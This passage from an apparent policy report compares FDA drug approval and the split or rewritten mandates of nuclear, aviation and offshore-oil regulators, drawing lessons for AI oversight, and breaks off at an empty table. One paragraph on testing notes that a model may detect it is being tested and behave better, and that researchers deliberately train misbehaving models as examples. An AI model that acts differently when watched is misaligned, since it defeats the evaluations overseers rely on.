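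Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a statistical model to 15 years of data ending in 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. It predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall, about 25 drugs a year, to the law.

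Losing those drugs would have mattered little if they didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth, but demand hardly fell over four years.

Expert opinion was more mixed. The American Medical Association had evaluated 80 of the new drugs from 1960 to 1962, and Peltzman classed 16 of them as possibly ineffective or as no better than a cheaper alternative. Only 9 of 94 drugs from 1964 to 1970 fell into those groups. But California's public programmes would pay for 43 percent of the drugs from 1946 to 1962 and only 29 percent of the later ones.

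Peltzman concluded that the law hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs would have. In Seidman's summary, consumers saved roughly $100 million a year by spending less on ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million a year because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because companies competed less.

The estimate of waste depends on doctors being able to tell which drugs work. Seidman points out that a doctor generally learns little from experience without large controlled experiments, and can't read all the professional literature. If so, demand for a useless drug could stay steady because doctors never found out it was useless. Peltzman's article also leaves out the law's effects on safety.

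### Was the law responsible?

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's model includes only influences on demand, so it attributes to the law the effects of anything that made new drugs harder to supply. Companies might have used up the easiest ideas in the 1950s. Toxicology was becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have run many of the new tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that this fear would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA had stopped working for a couple of years.

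Grabowski and colleagues found little support for FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt's 1974 argument that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Most academic lists of important drugs showed a decline. New drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 accounted for 20 percent of total sales, compared with 5.5 percent for those introduced a decade later.

Britain offers a better comparison, because it had a similar drug industry but a very different regulatory system. According to figures Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. If the American number would otherwise have kept pace with Britain's, the law reduced it by 54 percent. Peltzman's model implies a 61 percent reduction. The British comparison may understate the effect, because a company that expected high costs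 in the American market might have dropped a drug in both countries.

Seidman describes a related comparison by the pharmacologist William Wardell, who listed the drugs available in each country from 1962 to 1971 and found that the United States lagged considerably. Critics called this the "drug lag", and Congress's auditor later identified several causes. According to an article on the Cato Institute's website, fixing most of them required better working practices at the FDA and in the industry, not new laws or rules.

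The law therefore probably caused much of the decline. Congress had raised the standard of evidence FDA reviewers had to apply, so the decline doesn't show that they were timid. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments, not from the agency's decision. One application by the drug company Parke-Davis ran to 27 pages in 1938, another to 430 in 1958, and a third to about 72,000 in 1968. Bolder reviewers could have saved some time at the end of this process, but cheaper ways to test drugs might have saved much more.

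### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

Whether the FDA's standard is too strict depends partly on what the drug treats. In a conventional trial, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what that chance should be to minimize overall harm to patients.

Their method weighs the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works. An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), measures a disease's severity as its deaths plus its years of disability, divided by its deaths plus its cases. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The paper sets the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every drug. Rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug that works therefore counts as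 about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, it counts as about 70% as bad.

Suppose a trial gives each drug a score that averages zero if the drug is useless and d if it works, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the best cut-off for approval is

d/2 − ln(r)/d

where r is the harm of a wrong rejection divided by the harm of a wrong approval. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's best trial for pancreatic cancer, each group has 1,027 patients, which makes d about 2.83. With r at 10.1, the cut-off is about 0.60, and a useless drug has roughly a 27 percent chance of exceeding it. The conventional cut-off is 1.96.

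The full calculation also counts harm to patients during the trial and the cost of delay. It gives these results for five of the 25 diseases covered:

| Disease | American cases in 2010 | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 1.2 million | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% |
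| Chronic kidney disease | 9.9 million | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

By this measure, the 2.5 percent standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, but those five make up about three-quarters of all the cases. The Mercatus Center cites the 2015 version to support its argument that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. The results support that argument for most of the deadliest diseases but contradict it for diabetes and breast cancer.

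The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one drug in five works, the optimal chance of a useless drug passing the same pancreatic cancer trial falls from about 27 percent to 14 percent. The FDA has also often asked for two successful trials. A useless drug would pass both only 0.06 percent of the time, which is stricter than the calculated optimum for every disease on the list.

An AI regulator could use the same method to set different standards for different dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and bad medical advice. It would need estimates of how much harm each kind of mistake does, and these are much harder to get for AI than for diseases with decades of health statistics.

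### Faster reviews, and perhaps more mistakes

By the late 1980s, companies and patients were pressing the FDA to decide faster. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return it agreed to meet deadlines. It later promised to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs.

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of the fall probably came from the extra reviewers that the fees paid for, and some from the deadlines. The agency's blocking power did not change.

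In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported a possible drawback of deadlines, after comparing drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. FDA staff pointed out mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later received a severe safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

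The gap is only about 2.5 times its standard error, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points. It also depends on small numbers, since five percent of 226 drugs is about 11, and Carpenter admitted that the original data had left out four or five warnings.

Deadlines may also not be the cause, because a drug that raises difficult safety questions is likely to take up all the time available and is more likely to cause trouble later, with or without a deadline. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli make a broader criticism of a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and three other researchers, saying that it left out obvious differences between drugs and used data with clear errors. After correcting for these, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had an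 interest in this result, but the criticism is reasonable.

If deadlines caused the whole gap in the 2008 figures, they would account for about nine of the 88 drugs. Some of those nine may have needed only a stronger warning label, and patients would have received many of the other drugs sooner. There is strong evidence that fees and deadlines together made the FDA faster, but much weaker evidence that they made it careless.

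The fees also matter for a duty to promote safe practice, because at first the FDA could spend them only on work before approval. The staff who watched for side effects afterwards had to rely on ordinary government funding. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that the FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which gives them leverage over it. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency planned to spend that year on reviewing new drugs.

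### Duties beyond refusal

In 1997 Congress wrote a statement of the FDA's mission into law. The agency must promote public health by reviewing research "promptly and efficiently", and it must protect public health by ensuring that products are safe and effective. The first duty is mainly to review quickly, although it sounds like a duty to promote safe practice. Its effect on review times is hard to detect because they had begun to fall before 1997, and the fees and deadlines are enough to explain most of the change.

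The Critical Path Initiative, which the FDA launched in 2004, was much closer to a duty to promote safe practice, although Congress had not specifically ordered it. FDA officials argued that the science of testing drugs had fallen behind the science of discovering them. In 2006 they published a list of 76 projects that could help testing catch up, and the agency worked with companies, universities and a new non-profit, the Critical Path Institute.

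One of the clearest results was a set of tests for kidney damage. Drug companies had each developed their own tests but had little reason to share them or check one another's. The Critical Path Institute persuaded them to pool their data. In 2008 the FDA accepted seven substances in urine as signs of kidney damage in rats, but it accepted a similar set for early trials in people only in 2018. The initiative changed practice slowly and in a narrow area, even though doctors already understood kidney damage well.

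The FDA is now trying to replace many animal tests. Congress removed the requirement for animal testing from drug law in 2022, and in April 2025 the agency published a plan to make animal tests the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. The alternatives include computer models and small devices lined with living human cells. It is too early to say whether these alternatives will predict harm to patients better than animal tests do.

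This programme suggests that relying on a veto alone can keep old testing methods in use. A company that wants approval will run the tests it knows reviewers accept, even if better ones exist, because an unfamiliar test could delay its application. Outside scientists can invent a better test, but only the regulator can assure companies that reviewers will accept it.

### Does a veto create its own science?

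Supporters of a veto can reply that companies would never have run most of these trials without one. The AI Now Institute argues that the information produced by the FDA's control over the market should interest AI regulators as much as the products it blocks. It cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute sees a parallel in AI, where developers have strong reasons not to disclose how their systems work and where they fail.

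This is a good argument about individual products. Few people outside a company would pay for a large trial of its new drug. The veto also puts pressure on companies that is hard to replace after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. An AI regulator that needs an answer from a developer should get it before approving the model.

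The argument is weaker for methods of testing. Scientists already knew how to run "adequate and well-controlled investigations" when Congress demanded them in 1962. Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council had published its randomised trial of a tuberculosis drug in 1948. Carpenter and Ezell say that the FDA's standards developed along with pharmacology and statistics, and its phased trials owed much to the separately funded National Cancer Institute.

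The FDA's experience with approvals also encouraged research into substitute measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, that can be observed before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The agency's veto created a large market for good testing methods, and public money paid for many of them.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help approval regulation work for drugs. In 2024 they judged that AI might not yet meet them, but they did not rule out that it would later. The last column of the table gives an assessment for frontier models in late 2026.

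| Condition | How drugs meet it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can identify the product | Each drug is a specific molecule | Poorly met |
| The regulator can identify the firms | Companies patent and register their drugs | Mostly met |
| Tests can identify and measure the risks | Researchers know most of the likely side effects | Poorly met |
| The regulator can see that firms have run the tests | Companies register trials and report the results | Partly met |
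| The regulator can detect unapproved products | Insurers and pharmacies rarely handle them | Partly met |
| The industry and other institutions help | There are few enough firms, and doctors control prescribing | Partly met |

Modifying AI models makes it hard to decide what counts as a new product, and it also makes safety evidence harder to combine. Drug reviewers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If thousands of companies have each adapted a model differently, reviewers may learn little about the others from a failure at one. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style review fits finished applications better than the underlying models. Reviewing applications would work for a medical chatbot, but it would do less about a model that could help with a cyberattack in almost any application.

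Release is also a less suitable point of control for AI than for drugs. A drug that fails its trials goes unused and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could copy an unreleased AI model, and its developer can use it internally. The leading developers now do a growing share of their research with AI, and their strongest models are unreleased. A veto over release alone wouldn't cover this use, so a legislature might also need to require approval for large training runs or internal use.

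Identifying the firms is easier. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and training them takes so much computing power that data-centre operators can notice an unreported attempt. But adapting an existing model takes less computing power, and many more organisations can do it. A national regulator also can't stop a developer abroad from publishing a model's weights. The best open models are only some months behind the leading models, so refusing to approve a model at home might provide only months of protection against some dangers.

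A law granting access to test results could fix much of the regulator's difficulty in seeing them. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where American government agencies employed over 60,000 examiners in 2022 and could follow hundreds or thousands of indicators for each large bank. AI developers keep far less consistent records and have reasons not to share them. Even with a strong access law, the regulator would need years to match bank supervision, because it would have to hire people who understand the records.

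AI also lacks the professionals who provide a further check on drugs after the FDA approves them. Doctors can decline to prescribe an approved drug and insurers can refuse to pay for it, which the AI Now Institute describes as a second line of defence. A company that buys an AI system may have nobody with the knowledge or the authority to reject it.

The testing condition is the most important, because without it, meeting the others would only let a regulator enforce decisions based on poor evidence. The number of tests isn't the main problem, since sending a model a million prompts costs far less than recruiting 3,000 patients. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. For a model failure that never occurs in a million prompts, the true rate is probably below 3 in a million.

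But this calculation is valid only if the test prompts resemble real use, which includes attackers searching for the one prompt in a billion that works. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better, whereas a patient's liver doesn't change how it responds to a drug because it is in a trial. Tests can also miss harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

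Methods for testing AI models have improved since 2024, but they still can't reliably show that a capable model will behave safely once people are using it. A test can also go out of date within a year as models become more capable. Drug researchers can check a new liver test against many drugs known to have damaged livers, but AI researchers have few comparable failures, so they often have to create examples by deliberately training a model to misbehave.

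Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learn from them, as drug regulators did over the decades after 1906. They acknowledge that the most catastrophic AI risks may call for strict rules from the start, because the world might not recover from the accident that showed they were needed. A legislature that granted a veto now would need to fund better tests at the same time, since the regulator would have to start making decisions before anyone knew how to make them well.

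## Agencies whose mandates were split or rewritten

Congress changed the FDA's standards and deadlines without splitting the agency. After other failures, governments have taken duties away from a regulator, usually the duty to help its industry grow.

| Regulator | What critics blamed | What prompted the change | The change |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Atomic Energy Commission | Its duty to develop nuclear power | Years of complaints about weak safety rules | Congress split it in 1974 |
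| Federal Aviation Administration | Its duty to promote air commerce | The ValuJet crash of 1996 | Congress reworded its mandate in 1996 |
| U.S. Minerals Management Service | Its duties to lease the seabed and collect oil revenue | The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 | The Interior Department split it in 2010 and 2011 |
| Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Its place in a ministry that promoted nuclear power | The Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 | Parliament replaced it in 2012 |

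As with the FDA, much else was changing at the same time as these mandates, and nobody left a similar agency alone for comparison.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging and licensing them. The Act's purpose clause, which is still in Title 42 of the *United States Code*, called for "a program to encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy, as far as national defence and public health and safety allowed. Safety was therefore a limit on promotion rather than the programme's aim. According to Carrigan, critics complained throughout the 1960s and early 1970s that the AEC's safety rules were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the damage from one.

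Congress abolished the AEC in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974). A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection. Reactor development went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The NRC also got an office to do research for what the U.S. Code's *Establishment and transfers* calls the "confirmatory assessment" of licensing. This let the NRC check a company's safety claims itself, but left the design of better reactors to others. The 1974 Act also required the directors of nuclear companies to tell the NRC about any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, according to ELR's summary, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. The NRC therefore had a blocking power and a fairly narrow duty to promote safe practice, without the AEC's job of developing the industry. An AI regulator that could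 block models and had to build its own tests would have a similar mandate.

This arrangement did not prevent the worst accident in American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the cooling water. A study begun by the AEC and published by the NRC in 1975 had found that small leaks and operator errors were a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated, but reactor reviewers had made little use of it. Two months before the accident, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary because outside scientists had criticised how it presented the risks.

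President Carter's commission of inquiry found signs that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which is plausible because many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC. But the neglected study is at least as worrying for anyone designing an AI regulator, because the NRC had the relevant finding more than three years before the accident and nothing required its reviewers to act on it.

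No American power reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share what operators had learned. Both happened without any change to the NRC's basic mandate.

### Why Americans stopped ordering reactors

A regulator with no duty to promote its industry might block too much. President Trump made this argument in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the downsides. It also objects that the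 NRC bills companies by the hour for reviewing their applications, and so collects more money when reviews are slow.

The dates don't fit this explanation very well. The NRC opened in January 1975, so the productive period includes its first four years. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including those ordered in 1974, when the AEC was still in charge. They cancelled coal plants too. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. High interest rates also made it expensive to borrow for a plant that could take ten years to build.

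Regulation added to the cost of reactors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to plants that were already under construction, and the resulting delays were especially expensive because interest rates were high. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of regulation from other influences on cost. The NRC rarely refused a licence outright, but as with drugs, the refusal rate is a poor guide to how many projects the regulator deterred.

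The two reactors that did open are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC authorised them in 2012, along with two of the same design in South Carolina. The Georgia reactors opened about seven years late, at more than twice the expected cost. The owners of the South Carolina pair abandoned them partly built in 2017. All four had licences, so something other than the NRC's veto must explain much of the trouble. The fall in reactor orders is therefore weak evidence that a safety-only mandate makes a regulator block too much.

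### Aviation after 1996

The FAA's mandate changed less than the AEC's. Congress put safety first in 1996 but left in place a duty to encourage civil aeronautics.

It is also unclear whether the old wording contributed to the ValuJet crash. The plane crashed, killing 110 people, after a fire in a cargo hold containing oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed without safety caps. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire-suppression systems in such holds. The NTSB had recommended both in 1988, after an earlier fire, but the FAA decided they would cost too much and didn't require them until 1998. The FAA may have wanted to spare the airlines the expense, but a regulator with no promotional duty could also have misjudged the costs and benefits.

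American airlines became much safer over the next two decades. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, almost sixteen years passed before another crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. The new wording probably contributed little to this. In the late 1990s the FAA and the industry set up a joint safety team, which studied accident data and agreed on equipment and training to prevent the most common kinds of crash. The FAA says that this work, together with new aircraft and rules, reduced the risk of death by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The team's work, much of it voluntary, is a good example of promoting safe practice.

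*Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), a history of American aviation, gives more of the credit to a different separation. It treats the creation of the FAA in 1958 and the NTSB in 1967 as the turning point, which split rulemaking from accident investigation. Woolard argues that the sharpest falls in accident rates came around the time of such reforms. But airlines were also switching to jets and better navigation equipment, so the timing can't show how much the reforms contributed. The ValuJet case partly supports Woolard's argument, because an independent investigator could say publicly that the regulator had made a mistake. But the FAA had already ignored the same advice for eight years, which shows the limits of such a body.

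The 737 MAX crashes exposed problems that the 1996 change had not fixed. Two of these Boeing airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the FAA had not properly understood this software when it approved the aircraft. The FAA office overseeing Boeing's approval work had about 45 staff to supervise about 1,500 Boeing employees, who did much of that work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them.

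The House transportation committee published its findings in September 2020. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, with results the pilot considered catastrophic. They did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 percent of those who replied perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying.

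Some of this looks like the behaviour of an agency that still wanted to help its industry. Congress had encouraged that attitude by passing laws in 2012 and 2018 that pressed the FAA to hand more work to manufacturers. But much of the trouble arose because Boeing knew far more about the aircraft than the FAA did, and removing promotion from the agency's mandate could not change that. The people doing the checks also still depended on the firm they were checking, unlike the auditors in Gujarat after the reforms there.

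Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, then told Congress that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. Federal law called for "expeditious and orderly development, subject to environmental safeguards". As in the Atomic Energy Act, protection was a condition on development.

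In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. Several million barrels of oil spilled. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the Minerals Management Service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced a plan to divide it. The department separated the revenue office in October 2010 and split the rest of the agency into two bureaus a year later, one for leasing and one for safety.

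Carrigan studied the history of MMS from 1982 and found little support for many critics' belief that it had been lenient with oil companies because more drilling brought in more revenue. The staff who collected revenue had very little to do with the staff who oversaw drilling. In 2008, 56 percent of the accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1 percent in Louisiana. Among engineers and investigators, 69 percent worked in Louisiana and 5 percent in Colorado. Their computer systems were not fully linked, and the offshore staff did not always pass on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed.

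Before 1982, the U.S. Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, collected oil and gas revenue so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The Interior Department therefore separated revenue collection from the Survey.

Critics also pointed out that MMS could spend some of the rent from its leases. Carrigan replies that this rent came only from leases that weren't yet producing oil, so approving more production would have reduced it. Congress also decided in advance how much the agency could keep.

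Carrigan adds that if MMS had sacrificed safety for revenue, it should at least have been good at collecting revenue. But from 1986 to 2009, GAO wrote 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue collection and only seven mainly about its offshore work. Congress and GAO may have criticised the safety work less because they weren't examining it, which weakens this evidence. In the agency's first 13 years, its staff testified at 21 congressional hearings where offshore regulation was an important subject, but in the next 15 years only one hearing discussed it at any length.

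Revenue collection may also have harmed safety by competing with it for money. From 1983 to 1997, the budget for offshore regulation fell by 24 percent after inflation. Offshore staff fell from almost 1,100 to 853, while revenue staff rose from 466 to 691. Until 1997, when Congress let MMS spend more of the rent, each extra dollar for revenue collection was associated with about two dollars less for offshore work.

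Carrigan takes this as a sign that the two groups were rivals rather than partners. It also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of how measurable work displaces other work, since Congress could count missing royalties more easily than accidents that hadn't happened. But the estimate rests on only 27 years of budgets, and two budgets that move in opposite directions over time can look connected when they are not.

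The duty to develop offshore oil is a more likely cause of lax oversight. One division handled both leasing and safety, and politicians increasingly cared about leasing. A 1995 law reduced royalties to encourage drilling in deep water. A 2006 law required MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. From 1996 to 2009, the budgets for assessing and leasing the seabed grew 3.7 percent a year, while the budget for regulation grew 2.3 percent. President Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling weeks before the spill. Carrigan concludes that MMS would have had to defy Congress, the president, the industry and much of the public to put safety first.

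The agency had also shifted its inspections towards inexperienced companies and relaxed its oversight of those it knew best, including BP, one of the largest producers in the Gulf. An honest regulator might do the same, as in Carpenter's model.

Personal ties mattered too. Investigators found that staff at one Louisiana office accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from oil companies. An employee there said that almost all the inspectors had worked for those companies, and some had known the companies' staff all their lives. Dividing the agency did not change where it could recruit people who understood oil rigs. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if most of the experts it could hire had worked for the leading developers.

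The split also brought back an old problem. Before 1982, two agencies had shared leasing and regulation, which led to delays, duplicated work and disputes over who was responsible for what. That was one reason for combining the functions in MMS. In 2016 GAO reported that reorganising the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The United States hasn't had another offshore spill as large as Deepwater Horizon, but MMS had also operated for 28 years before a spill of that size occurred.

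### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had a safety mandate, but it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was in charge of promoting nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an official who was strict with a power company might later work for people who wanted that company to expand.

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry concluded the following year that Japan's nuclear safety agency and the plant's owner had both known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off the plant's power. The agency had not made the company fix the problem. The inquiry blamed collusion between the agency and the company, as well as the regulators' lack of expertise.

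As Carrigan describes, the government announced in August 2011 that it would merge the agency with an advisory commission and move it to the Environment Ministry. Parliament chose a more independent design in 2012. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The law generally prevents the authority's staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

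The new regulator has been much more willing to use its blocking power. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and all those that survived it were out of operation by late 2013. Only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In November 2024 the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it. This was its first formal refusal under the stricter safety standards it introduced in 2013.

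Of the four reforms, this one preceded the clearest change in a regulator's conduct. But the agency's parent ministry was far from the only thing that changed in Japan. In 2014 the authority absorbed a separate body of nuclear safety experts, which made it better able to do its own research. Courts and local governments kept some reactors closed, and owners retired others instead of paying for upgrades. Even the old agency would probably have become stricter after a disaster on this scale.

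The history is still a good reason to look beyond a regulator's statute. An AI regulator whose only legal duty was to protect the public could still face pressure to approve models if it belonged to a ministry for industry, especially if its staff expected to spend their careers in that ministry.

### Bringing promotion back to the NRC

Fifty years after Congress abolished the AEC, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 began to restore part of the agency's promotional role. The Act required the NRC to update its mission statement to include a commitment to regulate in a way that "is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

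Christopher Hanson, the NRC's chair at the time, thought this changed little. In *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*, Hanson (2025) argued that avoiding unnecessary limits is different from promoting reactors. An early draft of the bill would have amended the 1974 Act, but Congress had settled for changing the mission statement. The NRC would still decide whether a reactor was safe enough, and had no authority to weigh the reactor's benefits to society when doing so. Another NRC paper took the broader view that the agency should keep nuclear energy's strategic importance in mind.

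Hanson proposed wording close to the Act's, but in January 2025 the commissioners chose a statement that describes the NRC as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025). It ends with "for the benefit of society and the environment", which Hanson had called redundant.

President Trump's order four months later was much more plainly promotional. It said the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It also set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. The NRC would have at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and its hourly fees would be capped.

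These changes could correct a regulator that had been too cautious, or make a balanced one too lenient. Neither the Act nor the order removed the legal requirement that a reactor adequately protect the public.

A year after the order, NRC (2026) reported that it had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower. It had also approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan and renewed the licences of 18 reactors, including one renewal that took less than 12 months. The order may have sped up these decisions, but it didn't start the projects. TerraPower had applied in 2024, and the owner of Palisades had begun seeking approval in 2023. Demand for electricity from data centres was also giving companies new reasons to build.

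The order required the NRC to finish rewriting its rules by 23 November 2026. In March, officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). In July, the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. By September, its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027, as Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*.

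There is little sign so far that reviewers have stopped asking hard questions. The NRC's more serious enforcement actions numbered 71 in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. In October 2026 the NRC extended a fast-track review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. The applicant, Orano, had been slow to answer questions, and the NRC had found a "high-impact technical issue" in the design criteria, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). The NRC also dropped some of its plans to restrict how the public can challenge a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), but it set strict deadlines for hearing those challenges.

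The risks to the NRC's expertise are more worrying. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most senior and experienced people and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House's budget plan would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Having fewer experts would make an 18-month deadline harder to meet safely.

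Outside checks on the NRC's research are also shrinking. Since 1957 a committee of independent experts has advised the government on reactor safety. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule that would end the committee's three-yearly reviews of the agency's safety research. The committee would also lose the authority to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The changes take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC says this will focus the committee on new and important safety questions, but it would also leave the NRC with fewer outsiders to point out when its research is poor.

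The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work, has become a more important safety authority. Seven new small reactor designs achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction in 2026, five of them under Energy Department pilot programmes that didn't require an NRC licence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). An NRC rule completed in October lets companies reuse data from such projects when applying for a commercial licence.

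The NRC promises to review these applications independently. But Trump has ordered it to concentrate on risks from new uses of the design, not on those that the Energy Department has already addressed. The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, would then be the first to judge many of the risks, much as the AEC was before 1974. For AI, the equivalent would be a ministry that funded a model, tested it and passed its conclusions to a regulator with instructions not to repeat the work.

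The order made the NRC send rule changes to the White House. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says this has compromised the agency's independence. Nieh disagrees and says the NRC still makes its own regulatory decisions.

Accident figures won't soon show how the NRC's new mandate affects safety, because many of the reactors that companies are now proposing won't open until the 2030s. Staff surveys could give an earlier warning. Of the NRC employees who responded in 2023, 83 percent said they identified with the agency's mission. If the new mandate leaves them unsure whether safety or deployment comes first, that figure may well fall long before anything goes wrong at a reactor.

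## How government AI bodies have acted so far

Britain and the United States set up the first government bodies for testing frontier AI models in 2023, so the record covers only about three years. The table sorts these bodies and their European and Chinese counterparts by powers and duties.

| Body | Power to block | Duty to promote safe practice | Duty to promote the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
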